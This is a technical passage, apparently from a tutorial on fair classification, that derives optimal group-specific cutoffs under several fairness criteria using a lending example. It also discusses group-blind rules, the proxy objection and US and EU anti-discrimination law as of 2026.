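The multiplier is again the marginal loss of accuracy. Among 1,000 applicants, 360 are good borrowers from group 1 and 160 are good borrowers from group 0. In group 1, rejecting an applicant at the cutoff of 0.549 adds 0.097 expected mistakes and removes 0.549 expected good borrowers from those approved, or about 64 mistakes per unit of true positive rate. In group 0, approving an applicant at the cutoff of 0.417 adds 0.166 expected mistakes and 0.417 expected good borrowers, also about 64 mistakes per unit. Group 0's cutoff again moves further, this time because the group has fewer good borrowers.

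As under demographic parity, the multiplier has an upper bound, here $p_{1,1} = 0.36$, where the cutoff for group 1 reaches one. For predictive equality, the bound is $p_{0,0} = 0.24$, where the cutoff for group 0 reaches zero. If group 0 starts with the higher rate, the bounds on the size of $t$ are $p_{0,1}$ and $p_{1,0}$, respectively.

### Equalized odds

Equalized odds limits both error-rate gaps, so the rule has two multipliers, $t_1$ for the true positive rates and $t_2$ for the false positive rates. Zeng and colleagues give the cutoff as

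$$\theta_a = \frac{p_{a,1}p_{a,0} + (2a-1)\,t_2\,p_{a,1}}{2p_{a,1}p_{a,0} + (2a-1)\,(t_2\,p_{a,1} - t_1\,p_{a,0})}.$$

Their appendix drops the factor $2a-1$ from the numerator, which gives the wrong cutoff for group 0. The formula is easier to check as a cutoff on the odds of repayment:

$$\frac{\theta_a}{1-\theta_a} = \frac{1+(2a-1)\,t_2/p_{a,0}}{1-(2a-1)\,t_1/p_{a,1}}.$$

The numerator reweights bad loans, and the denominator reweights good borrowers who are turned down. Setting $t_2=0$ gives the rule for equality of opportunity, and setting $t_1=0$ gives the rule for predictive equality.

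With a tolerance, the lender often needs to enforce only one of the two limits. If the best rule under one limit also meets the other, it is the best rule under both. In the example with a tolerance of 0.05, the best rule for predictive equality has cutoffs of 0.543 and 0.448. Its gap in true positive rates is 0.048, so it is also the best rule for equalized odds.

Exact parity on both rates requires cutoffs of 0.567 and 0.433, with $t_1 = -0.064$ and $t_2 = 0.130$. $t_1$ is negative because exact predictive equality slightly overcorrects the true positive rates, leaving group 0 ahead by 0.3 percentage points, and $t_1$ has to offset that lead. Closing this small gap takes a large multiplier because the true and false positive rates move almost together as the cutoffs change. Under equalized odds, therefore, neither multiplier alone measures how much performance is lost to fairness.

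Xian and Zhao (2024) point out in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* that the optimal rule under equalized odds may have to randomise, so two fixed cutoffs aren't always enough. A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate as the cutoff moves. Fixed cutoffs can give both groups the same pair of rates only where their curves meet. If one curve lies above the other everywhere except at the ends, fixed cutoffs can match the rates only if the lender approves everyone or no one.

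In a simple example with two groups, half the applicants in each would repay, and scores are uniform from 0 to 1 in group 1 and from 0.25 to 0.75 in group 0. At a cutoff of 0.5, the true and false positive rates are 75% and 25% in group 1 but 62.5% and 37.5% in group 0, where the scores are less informative. No other cutoff does better for group 0. The lender can match group 0's rates in group 1 by picking half of group 1's applicants at random, ignoring their scores, and deciding each case with a fair coin toss. This is optimal under exact equalized odds, but it raises the error in group 1 from 25% to 37.5% and changes nothing for group 0.

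At a tolerance of 0.05, the best rule here still randomizes decisions in group 1, which contradicts the theorem of Zeng and colleagues that fixed cutoffs are enough at every positive tolerance. Xian and Zhao's classifier adds a little random noise to the scores and amplifies it in the better-predicted group when the curves don't cross. They acknowledge that people with identical features may then get different decisions, and suggest a looser tolerance for anyone who finds that unacceptable.

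### Comparing the criteria

Here is the example lender under exact parity for each criterion, with group 1 first in each pair:

| Criterion | Cutoffs | Approved | Approved, among those who would repay | Approved, among those who would not | Extra mistakes per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500, 0.500 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 78.1%, 60.9% | 39.1%, 21.9% | 0 |
| Equality of opportunity | 0.549, 0.417 | 56.4%, 47.9% | 72.8%, 72.8% | 31.9%, 31.2% | 52 |
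| Predictive equality | 0.559, 0.424 | 55.2%, 47.1% | 71.7%, 72.0% | 30.4%, 30.4% | 55 |
| Equalized odds | 0.567, 0.433 | 54.1%, 45.9% | 70.7%, 70.7% | 29.3%, 29.3% | 56 |
| Demographic parity | 0.580, 0.380 | 52.5%, 52.5% | 69.1%, 77.4% | 27.6%, 35.9% | 120 |

Demographic parity adds more than twice as many mistakes as any of the other criteria. It also creates a new gap, with good borrowers from group 1 now 8 percentage points less likely to get a loan than those from group 0. A larger share of group 1 would repay, so when approval rates are equal, a smaller share of its good borrowers is approved.

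The best argument for demographic parity is that, as Denis and colleagues note, it doesn't depend on labels. Anyone with a list of applicants, their groups and the decisions can check it, without waiting years to see who repays. It also makes sense when the labels are suspect. If one group defaulted more often because earlier lenders charged it higher interest, the other criteria would treat its higher default rate as a fact about the group.

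A lender that trusts its labels has good reason to choose equality of opportunity. This criterion protects the applicants with the strongest claim to a loan, those who would repay, and a perfect classifier would satisfy it. However, it is harder to monitor because lenders seldom learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

Predictive equality matters most when a prediction of 1 is a burden. In the pretrial setting that Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied, a false positive means jailing someone who would not have committed a violent crime, and predictive equality makes the risk of this the same for innocent people in both groups. In lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults. A default can ruin the borrower, but few applicants would object if their group received fewer of these loans. Equalized odds provides the protections of both predictive equality and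 equality of opportunity, and in the example it makes only four more mistakes per 10,000 than equality of opportunity alone. But when the groups' ROC curves don't cross, it can require worse decisions about one group without benefiting the other.

### When one kind of mistake is worse

Most lenders lose more on a default than on a missed customer. Let $c$ be the cost of a bad loan and $1-c$ the cost of turning away a good borrower. The rule becomes

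$$\text{predict 1 when}\quad \eta > c + t\,w(x,a).$$

Without a fairness constraint, the cutoff is $c$, so a lender that breaks even at an 82% chance of repayment has $c = 0.82$. Under equality of opportunity, the cutoff for group $a$ is $c\,p_{a,1}/(p_{a,1}-(2a-1)t)$.

At $c = 1/2$ each mistake is weighted one half instead of one, so this $t$ is half the multiplier in the earlier formulas. If the example lender loses one and a half times as much on a default as on a missed good borrower, then $c = 0.6$. Demographic parity then requires $t = 0.048$, which puts the cutoffs at 0.68 and 0.48, and the lender approves 40% of each group. The shifts of 0.08 and 0.12 are the same as before only because the scores are uniform. With real scores, changing $c$ changes which applicants are near the cutoffs, so the lender has to find $t$ again.

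### More than two groups

With several groups, each has its own multiplier $t_a$. Zeng and colleagues show that under exact demographic parity the cutoffs are

$$\theta_a = \frac12 + \frac{t_a}{2p_a}, \qquad \sum_a t_a = 0.$$

The multipliers sum to zero because the constraint requires equal approval rates but does not set their level. If the sum were positive, the lender could lower the multiplier-weighted sum of approval rates by reducing every group's rate by the same amount, although this would leave the disparities unchanged. With two groups, the multipliers are $t$ and $-t$.

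It follows that the average cutoff, weighted by group share, is always one half, which provides a quick check on any implementation. The two-group example satisfies this, since $0.6 \times 0.58 + 0.4 \times 0.38 = 0.5$.

Suppose three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the applicants, with scores uniform from 0.2 to 1, from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0 to 0.8. A cutoff of 0.5 approves 62.5%, 50% and 37.5% of them. Exact parity requires cutoffs of 0.57, 0.47 and 0.37, with multipliers of 0.070, −0.018 and −0.052, and the lender then approves 53.75% of each group. The middle group's cutoff drops slightly, even though its approval rate was the average of the other two, because the largest group had the highest approval rate and so raises the common rate above 50%.

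When some difference between groups is tolerated, Xian and Zhao require every group's rate to lie within half the tolerance of a central value, which the optimisation chooses. This is equivalent to limiting the gap between every pair of groups to the tolerance, but it needs only 40 comparisons for 40 groups, instead of 780. Only groups at the edges of the allowed band have non-zero multipliers. With a tolerance of 0.10, the cutoffs in the three-group example are 0.534, 0.500 and 0.414, and nobody in the middle group gets a different decision.

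*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) compares each group with the whole population instead of with the other groups. With a tolerance of $\delta$, two groups on opposite sides of the population rate can be up to $2\delta$ apart, so a tolerance of 0.05 is looser here than in Xian and Zhao's paper. The paper also covers limits on ratios. With these limits, the multipliers no longer balance, because approving more people in every group can bring the ratio of two approval rates closer to one even if the difference between them stays the same.

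### Several attributes at once

A lender may have to be fair by sex, race and age at once. Yang and colleagues distinguish two versions of this requirement. Independent fairness compares groups on one attribute at a time, such as men with women, then older with younger applicants. Intersectional fairness compares groups defined by every combination of attributes, such as older women with younger men.

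Independent fairness can hide large gaps between combinations of attributes. If a lender receives equal numbers of applications from older men, younger men, older women and younger women, it could approve 60% of older men and younger women but only 40% of younger men and older women. It would still pass the separate tests for sex and age, because it would approve 50% of men, women, older applicants and younger applicants. For demographic parity, equal rates across all the combinations do guarantee equal rates across the broader groups they make up.

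For intersectional fairness, the lender treats each combination of attributes as a group and applies the rule for several groups. For independent fairness under demographic parity, the lender adds the shifts for each attribute, so an older woman's cutoff is one half plus a shift for her sex plus a shift for her age. Independent fairness needs far fewer multipliers. Zeng and colleagues mention that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission recognises 11 types of discrimination. Even if each involved only two categories, there would be 22 categories but 2,048 combinations, many with few or no people in a typical sample. A lender with that many attributes will probably have to choose which combinations matter.

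### More than two classes

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into those it expects to default, to pay late and to pay on time. Demographic parity now requires the same share of each group in every class. The best rule without a fairness limit picks the class with the highest probability. Denis and colleagues showed that the best fair rule for two groups subtracts a correction first. Under exact parity, it picks the class $k$ with the largest value of

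$$P(Y=k \mid x,a) - \frac{(2a-1)\,\beta_k}{p_a},$$

where each class has its own multiplier $\beta_k$. Only differences between the multipliers matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged. With two classes, the rule reduces to the familiar cutoff, with $t = \beta_1 - \beta_0$.

For example, suppose an applicant has a 30% chance of defaulting, 33% of paying late and 37% of paying on time. Group 1 has a share of 0.6 and group 0 a share of 0.4, and the multiplier is 0.03 for paying on time and zero for the other classes. If the applicant is in group 1, the adjusted value for paying on time is 0.37 − 0.03/0.6 = 0.32, which is below 0.33, so the lender predicts late payment. If the applicant is in group 0, it is 0.37 + 0.03/0.4 = 0.445, so the lender predicts payment on time.

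Xian and Zhao's method, LinearPost, extends this idea to the other criteria and to overlapping groups. It picks the class $y$ with the smallest value of

$$r(x,y) + \sum_k g(x,k)\,w(y,k),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the probability that predicting $y$ is a mistake, $g(x,k)$ is the probability that the person belongs to group $k$, and $w(y,k)$ is a charge for putting a member of that group in class $y$. The useful trick is to let the definition of a group include the label. For equality of opportunity, one group consists of people from group 1 who would repay. The lender doesn't know who they are, but for an applicant from group 1 the probability of belonging is just the score. The charge therefore grows with the score, as in the two-class rule.

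The problem is a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of putting each kind of applicant in each class. It minimises a weighted sum of these probabilities, subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Dividing the program's multipliers by the group shares gives the charges.

If many people have exactly the same adjusted value for two classes, neither method's formula determines how to split them, so both papers add random noise to avoid such ties. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that there are no ties. It proves that an optimal rule always picks among the classes with the highest adjusted value, at random if necessary. The proof requires only that some rule achieves exact parity, and for the usual criteria, putting everyone in the same class does so.

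They also propose a smoothed version of the rule that is easier to compute. It chooses each class with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta/\tau)$, where $\beta$ is now the class's adjusted value and $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. With adjusted values of 0.55 and 0.45 and $\tau = 0.05$, the rule chooses the class with the higher value 88% of the time. A smaller $\tau$ makes the choice nearly deterministic. Smoothing gives a simple formula, but some people get the lower-valued decision by chance even when there is no tie to break.

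### Criteria that don't lead to shifted thresholds

Accuracy parity requires the same error rate in each group. Yang and colleagues were, as far as they know, the first to characterise the optimal rule for it. In their formula the correction is proportional to $1-2\eta$, which is zero when $\eta = 1/2$. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, changing the multiplier doesn't move the cutoff until the multiplier is so large that everyone in one group is tied. The Bayes classifier already has the lowest possible error in each group, so the only way to equalise the error rates is to make more mistakes in the group with the lower rate. It doesn't matter which mistakes these are. The example lender needs no correction, since its error rate is already 28.75% in both groups.

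Predictive parity fails in a different way. It compares positive predictive values, the share of approved applicants who repay:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, A=a) = \frac{E[\eta f \mid A=a]}{E[f \mid A=a]}.$$

The lender's decisions appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so the disparity isn't linear in them, and the effect of one approval depends on who else gets a loan. LinearPost doesn't cover this criterion either.

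In another 2022 paper, *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Predictive Parity*, Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng proved that group thresholds are still optimal under predictive parity when the groups don't differ too much, but may not be when they do. For example, suppose scores run uniformly from 0.6 to 1 in group 1 and nobody in group 0 has a score above 0.7. Approving everyone in group 1 gives a positive predictive value of 0.8, and raising the cutoff only increases it. Group 0 can't reach 0.8 with any cutoff. If the lender makes loans in both groups, it can equalise the two values only by turning down some of the best applicants in group 1.

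### An exact solution for sufficiency

Sufficiency requires predictive parity and also equal false omission rates, where the false omission rate is the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid. A given decision then implies the same chance of repayment whichever group the applicant comes from. Even scores that equal the true repayment probabilities don't guarantee this. In the uniform example, which has such scores, a cutoff of one half leads to 75% of approved applicants repaying in group 1 and 65% in group 0. Among rejected applicants, 35% in group 1 and 25% in group 0 would have repaid. The repayment rates of approved applicants differ because scores go up to 1 in group 1 but only to 0.8 in group 0.

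To satisfy sufficiency, the lender has to move the cutoffs in the opposite direction from the one the other criteria require. The best pair is 0.42 for group 1 and 0.62 for group 0. With these cutoffs, 71% of approved applicants in each group repay, and 31% of rejected applicants in each group would have repaid. The lender approves 72.5% of group 1 and 22.5% of group 0, so the gap in approval rates doubles from 25 to 50 percentage points. The rule adds 120 mistakes per 10,000, as many as demographic parity does. This criterion is a poor choice for a lender worried about group 0's access to credit.

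Fixed cutoffs satisfy sufficiency here only because the score distributions have the same shape. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) solves the general problem for scores with finitely many values. Its method needs only scores that are calibrated within each group, not the true probabilities. Calibration means, for example, that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay in each group.

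Their solution is geometric. Plot the positive predictive value $p$ of a rule on one axis and its false omission rate $q$ on the other. If a share $\pi$ of a group would repay and the lender approves a share $\mu$, then

$$\pi = \mu p + (1-\mu)q,$$

so all the rules with the same approval rate lie on a straight line through the point $(\pi,\pi)$. The furthest point on the line belongs to a threshold rule, which approves the highest scores first and, if necessary, some of the people at the last score by lot. The lender can reach any point between that one and $(\pi,\pi)$ by mixing the threshold rule with a lottery that approves the same share of people. Suppose half of a group would repay and the best rule at some approval rate has $p = 0.8$. To bring $p$ down to 0.71, the lender uses the threshold for 70% of applicants and the lottery for the other 30%.

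Each group has its own region of reachable points. Sufficiency requires the same $p$ and $q$ in both groups, so the lender can choose only from the overlap. Benger and Ligett prove that the most accurate choice lies on the edge of the overlap, and their algorithm follows this edge piece by piece, solving a quadratic equation on each piece. A point on the edge of the overlap usually lies on the edge of one group's region but inside the other's. In that case, the first group gets a threshold rule and the second gets a partly random one.

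In a test of the algorithm on American credit scores for white and black borrowers, the best rule without a fairness limit was 88.2% accurate. Its positive predictive value was 0.91 for white borrowers and 0.79 for black borrowers, and its false omission rates were 0.20 and 0.13. The fair rule was 86.8% accurate and gave both groups a positive predictive value of 0.91 and a false omission rate of 0.23. It used a threshold for black borrowers, possibly with random decisions at the threshold itself, but no threshold could produce the required rates for white borrowers.

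On COMPAS, a ten-point score for the risk of reoffending, the best rule selected every black defendant with a score of 5 or more and again had to randomise more widely among white defendants. This second test is only an illustration, because Benger and Ligett assumed the scores were calibrated by giving each score the same reoffending rate in both groups. In a more realistic third test, they trained a model on Californian census data to predict income, calibrated it separately for men and women, and measured the result on people outside the training data. Accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.7%. The average gaps were about half a percentage point in positive predictive value and slightly less in false omission rate, so the rule nearly achieved sufficiency.

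Sufficiency and equalized odds are incompatible except in trivial cases. A lender committed to sufficiency can still use the same algorithm to find the sufficient rule with the smallest average gap in error rates. Benger and Ligett often found this rule nearly as accurate as the best one.

Sometimes the regions don't overlap. The common positive predictive value has to be above every group's repayment rate and no higher than any group's top score. In the earlier case, where 80% of group 1 would repay and nobody in group 0 scored above 0.7, no rule can satisfy sufficiency unless it makes the same decision for everyone in at least one group. Adding groups can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it, so a lender with many groups may have to settle for approximate sufficiency, for which Benger and Ligett have no exact solution.

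## Deciding without using the group

The cutoffs so far all depend on the applicant's group. A lender may not know the group, or the law may forbid using it in decisions. The lender can still narrow the gap by varying the cutoff with features correlated with the group, such as address. This reduces accuracy more than group thresholds do, and it can hurt some members of the group the lender wants to help.

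### American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which covers neutral practices with unequal results. A single cutoff that approves 62.5% of one group and 37.5% of another exposes the lender to a claim of disparate impact. Separate cutoffs of 0.58 and 0.38 close the gap but expose the lender to a claim of disparate treatment.

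Since 1991, section 703(l) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has explicitly forbidden employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to use different cutoff scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer could argue that a model's output is not a test, but it would be rash to rely on that argument. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other traits in any part of a credit transaction.

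Disparate impact has a shorter pedigree and is now in retreat. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), directed federal agencies to give such claims a low priority. The agencies went further in 2026:

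- On 22 April the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removes the "effects test", the name for disparate impact in credit law, from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives 21 July as the date it took effect. The NCLC, a consumer law centre, adds that the rule practically ends special-purpose credit programs at for-profit lenders, which had been a lawful way to lend to disadvantaged groups on special terms. A suit in the federal court in Washington seeks to vacate the rule.
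- On 9 June the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had been applying Title VII's disparate-impact provisions unconstitutionally. Its main target was the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the 80% rule.
- The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding its own disparate-impact regulation, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported. The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
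- The EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

None of this repeals the statute. The June opinion binds federal agencies but not courts, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private claims and claims under state law survive. So as of December 2026, an American employer with a large gap in selection rates faces less risk from the federal government than it did two years ago, but its applicants can still sue. The employer is no freer than before to close the gap with group thresholds. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises employers to review any policy that uses race or sex in employment decisions.

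A rule that doesn't use the group to make decisions is safer, though not certain to be safe. It treats two people with the same features alike, but the lender chose it to move approvals from one group to another, and that motive matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had discriminated by throwing out the results of a promotion exam because of the racial makeup of those who passed. Pauline Kim, a law professor, argued in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that *Ricci* concerned identifiable people who lost something they had earned, and that employers may still revise an algorithm for future applicants. The government's present position makes this argument riskier to rely on. The Justice Department objected that the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination, and a rule fitted to equalise rates is one response to such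 pressure.

### European law

In the European Union, the first obstacle is that the General Data Protection Regulation forbids the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the AI Act provided a legal basis for using one of these exceptions by allowing the provider of a high-risk AI system (the company that develops it) to process such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

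Article 4a matters for threshold shifting because it adds deployers, the organisations that use a system somebody else built. A bank that buys a credit model and corrects its cutoffs is a deployer, and the old paragraph didn't cover it. The new article also extends to systems that aren't high-risk. The conditions are strict, however:

- The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job.
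- The organisation must pseudonymise the data, limit and document access to them, and keep them from other parties.
- It must delete them once it has corrected the bias, or when their retention period ends if that comes first.

The article gives deployers and providers of other systems the permission but does not require them to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems for uses such as credit scoring and hiring do not have to examine their data for bias until December 2027, but the permission already applies so that they can prepare.

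The deletion condition suits a rule that needs the group only while the bank fits it, but is hard to reconcile with one that needs every new applicant's ethnicity. Permission to process the data also isn't permission to decide by group. For example, Article 4a doesn't cover sex, because sex isn't a special category, yet in *Test-Achats* (2011) the Court of Justice struck down the exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums.

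### Fitting with the group, deciding without it

Both legal systems allow more use of group membership in fitting a rule than in making decisions. The lender collects a calibration sample in which it knows each person's group, uses the sample to work out how the cutoff should vary with the other features, and applies that cutoff to new applicants without recording their group.

Leaving the group out altogether does not reduce the disparity. If the example lender can compute each score from the other features alone, its cutoff of one half already ignores the group, and the disparity is still 25 percentage points. To reduce it, the lender has to know how the features relate to the group, at least in the sample.

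American lenders can have difficulty getting the group labels needed to fit the rule, because credit regulations have generally barred them from asking applicants about race or sex, except for home loans. Many estimate race from surnames and addresses instead, and any errors in those estimates carry over into the fitted rule.

### The group-blind rule

Let $q(x) = P(A=1 \mid X=x)$ be the probability that a person with features $x$ belongs to group 1. The score also has to do without the group, so it becomes an average over both:

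$$\eta(x) = q(x)\,\eta(x,1) + \big(1-q(x)\big)\,\eta(x,0).$$

If people with the same features repay with probability 0.7 in one group and 0.5 in the other, and $q(x)=0.5$, the lender sees a score of 0.6 for all of them. This averaging can reduce accuracy before any fairness limit applies.

Menon and Williamson derive the rule from an unusual measure of fairness, which is how hard it is to guess applicants' groups from the lender's decisions. If the decisions give no clue to the group, approval rates are equal across groups. The lender therefore wants decisions that predict repayment well but predict the group badly.

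Both kinds of prediction have an error that depends on the decisions in the same simple way. As before, let a bad loan cost $c$ and a missed good borrower $1-c$. The expected cost is

$$E\big[(1-c)\,\eta(x)\,(1-f) + c\,(1-\eta(x))\,f\big] = \text{constant} + E\big[(c-\eta(x))\,f\big].$$

Now treat the same decisions as guesses that approved applicants belong to group 1, with a cost parameter $\bar c$ in place of $c$. The expected cost of the guesses is a constant plus $E[(\bar c - q(x))\,f]$. The lender minimises the first cost minus $\lambda$ times the second:

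$$\text{constant} - E\big[\big(\eta(x) - c - \lambda\,(q(x)-\bar c)\big)\,f\big].$$

The lender can again treat each applicant separately, so the rule is to

$$\text{predict 1 when}\quad \eta(x) - c - \lambda\,\big(q(x)-\bar c\big) > 0.$$

The difference $\eta(x)-c$ is the expected benefit of the loan when no fairness limit applies. The difference $q(x)-\bar c$ measures how much approval widens the disparity, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for widening it. The cutoff is higher for an applicant who probably belongs to group 1 and lower for one who probably belongs to group 0. At $q(x)=\bar c$, approval leaves the disparity unchanged and the cutoff is $c$.

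For a limit on the difference between selection rates, $\bar c$ has to equal group 1's share of applicants, which is 0.6 in the running example. Under the 80% rule, which limits the ratio of the rates instead, $\bar c$ rises to about 0.65 because the rule allows a somewhat higher approval rate in group 1.

Suppose now that the features reveal the group. Then $q(x)$ is 1 for everyone in group 1 and 0 for everyone in group 0, and the rule has just two cutoffs:

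$$\theta_1 = c + \lambda\,(1-\bar c), \qquad \theta_0 = c - \lambda\,\bar c.$$

With $c = 0.5$, $\bar c = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, these thresholds are 0.58 and 0.38, the same as the group thresholds for exact demographic parity. Group-aware decisions are therefore the special case where the group is one of the features.

### Weights for two criteria

Zeng and colleagues also extend their theory to decisions made without the group. The lender still approves when $\eta(x) > \tfrac12 + \tfrac{t}{2}\,w(x)$, but the weight can no longer depend on the group, so it becomes the expected weight of a person with features $x$. For demographic parity this gives

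$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p_1} - \frac{1-q(x)}{p_0} = \frac{q(x)-p_1}{p_1\,p_0}.$$

With $c=1/2$, this is Menon and Williamson's rule with $\bar c = p_1$ and $\lambda = t/(2p_1p_0)$. For equality of opportunity it gives

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)\,\eta(x,1)}{p_{1,1}} - \frac{\big(1-q(x)\big)\,\eta(x,0)}{p_{0,1}}.$$

The first product is the probability that the applicant is a good borrower from group 1, and the second is the probability that the applicant is a good borrower from group 0. Menon and Williamson write the same correction as a factor that multiplies the score. Their factor uses the probability that a person with features $x$ who repays belongs to group 1. Either way, the lender needs a sample that records both group and outcome for each person, whereas for demographic parity it could estimate the score and $q(x)$ from two separate samples.

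### Same score, different decisions

Suppose the example lender has a northern and a southern branch. Nine in ten applicants from group 1 go to the northern branch, and nine in ten from group 0 go to the southern one. Once the lender knows an applicant's score, the branch gives no further information about repayment, but it is strong evidence of the applicant's group. Among applicants with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, the range where the two groups overlap, $q(x)$ is 0.931 in the north and 0.143 in the south.

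Exact demographic parity requires $\lambda = 0.317$. The cutoff is then $0.5 + 0.317 \times 0.331 = 0.605$ in the north and $0.5 - 0.317 \times 0.457 = 0.355$ in the south. A northern applicant with a 55% chance of repaying is turned down, while a southern applicant with the same chance gets a loan, even though the two may well belong to the same group.

Compared with a cutoff of one half for everyone, these decisions change among every 1,000 applicants:

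| | Northern branch | Southern branch |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 0.605 | 0.355 |
| Group 1 | 71 lose a loan | 11 gain a loan |
| Group 0 | 5 lose a loan | 65 gain a loan |

Each group has an approval rate of 52.5%, the same as under group thresholds, but the lender changes 152 decisions instead of 120 and makes 190 extra mistakes per 10,000 decisions instead of 120. Some of the changes work against equal approval rates, and others have to offset them. For equality of opportunity, the cutoffs are 0.563 in the north and 0.398 in the south, and the lender makes 84 extra mistakes per 10,000 decisions instead of 52. A group-blind rule can never make fewer mistakes than the best group-aware rule, because a group-aware rule can also ignore the group.

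### The bias score

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, start from the decisions of the Bayes classifier and work out which of them to reverse. They give each applicant a bias score. In the notation used here, it is

$$s(x) = \frac{w(x)}{2\eta(x)-1}.$$

The size of the denominator is the expected accuracy the lender loses by reversing the decision, and the size of the numerator is the disparity the reversal removes or adds. When group 1 has the higher rate, a positive bias score means that the decision widens the gap, either by approving someone who is probably in group 1 or by refusing someone who is probably in group 0. The score is then the disparity that reversing the decision removes per expected mistake.

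The lender reverses a decision when $t\,s(x) > 1$. With two branches and exact demographic parity, $t = 0.152$, so it reverses decisions with a bias score above 6.57:

| Applicant | Decision at 0.5 | Bias score | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, 0.55 | Approve | 13.8 | Decline |
| North, 0.70 | Approve | 3.4 | Approve |
| South, 0.40 | Decline | 9.5 | Approve |
| South, 0.55 | Approve | −19.0 | Approve |

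The northern applicant with a score of 0.70 keeps the loan because refusing it would add too many expected mistakes relative to the disparity it would remove. The last applicant's negative score means the approval already narrows the gap.

These decisions are the same as those from the shifted cutoffs, since multiplying out $t\,s(x) > 1$ gives the earlier rule. The bias score also ranks applicants by how readily the correction would change their outcome, so a lender can see whose decision would change next if it tightened the limit. Equalized odds requires two bias scores, one for each error rate, and the lender reverses a decision when $t_1 s_1(x) + t_2 s_2(x) > 1$. The lender needs randomness only to break ties, although Zeng and colleagues describe the method as random flipping.

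### The proxy objection

*Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova, 2018) argues against using group membership to fit a classifier but not to make its decisions. In the paper's invented example, an employer hires on work experience, of which men have more on average. Because hair length predicts sex, a group-blind method that has to equalise hiring rates ends up favouring applicants with long hair. Some short-haired women who would have been hired on experience are therefore rejected, while some long-haired men benefit.

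In the lending example, the branch plays the same role as hair length. For every 1,000 applicants, five people from group 0 lose a loan because they applied at the northern branch, where most customers belong to group 1. A member of group 0 with a score of 0.60 is refused there, while a member of group 1 with a score of 0.36 gets a loan in the south. Lipton and colleagues object that such a rule discriminates within the group it is meant to help, against the members who least resemble the rest. They also object that it still treats people according to their group, but does so indirectly and less accurately.

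The side effects are worst when the features barely predict the group. Suppose the example lender knows only each applicant's score, not the branch. Between 0.2 and 0.8 the score gives no information about the group, so $q(x)$ is 0.6 and the cutoff stays at one half whatever the multiplier. But everyone above 0.8 belongs to group 1 and everyone below 0.2 to group 0. The most accurate group-blind rule with equal approval rates therefore refuses applicants with scores between 0.80 and 0.82 and lends to those between 0.02 and 0.20, while still refusing everyone between 0.20 and 0.50. It makes 795 extra mistakes per 10,000 decisions. It also fills group 0's quota with the people most likely to default, which doesn't help them.

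Lipton and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker who wants equal rates should use group thresholds openly. Moral objections aside, an American employer can't lawfully follow this advice, so its only alternative to a group-blind correction is no correction. With the two branches, group 0 gains 65 loans and loses 5, a net gain of 60, but the five members who lose loans are worse off.

Another reply is that every credit model relies on proxies, since income and address are related to race whether or not anyone corrects the output. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the two uses have different justifications. The lender can defend a feature's weight in the score to a refused applicant by showing that the feature predicts repayment, whereas the feature's weight in $q(x)$ reflects only how well it predicts the group.

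A better answer is to restrict the rule. The lender can require that a higher score never hurts an applicant whose other features stay the same, and it can keep features with no plausible connection to repayment out of $q(x)$. When the score is the only feature, the first restriction prevents the absurd result, but the lender can then reach parity only by approving everyone or no one. The second restriction would exclude the branch, which would remove most of the correction. A group-blind rule closes the gap with little loss only when the features nearly reveal the group, and then it differs little from the group thresholds that the law forbids.

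## Estimating the score and the multiplier from data

The examples so far used true probabilities of repayment, which no lender knows. A lender must estimate the scores, the group shares and the multiplier from records of past applicants and loans, then put the estimates into the formulas in place of the true values. Statisticians call the result a plug-in rule.

### The steps in order

Suppose the lender has records of 10,000 people from both groups.

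1. It splits the records at random into three samples. In their simulations, Denis and colleagues used 60% for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing, which here would be 6,000, 2,000 and 2,000 people.
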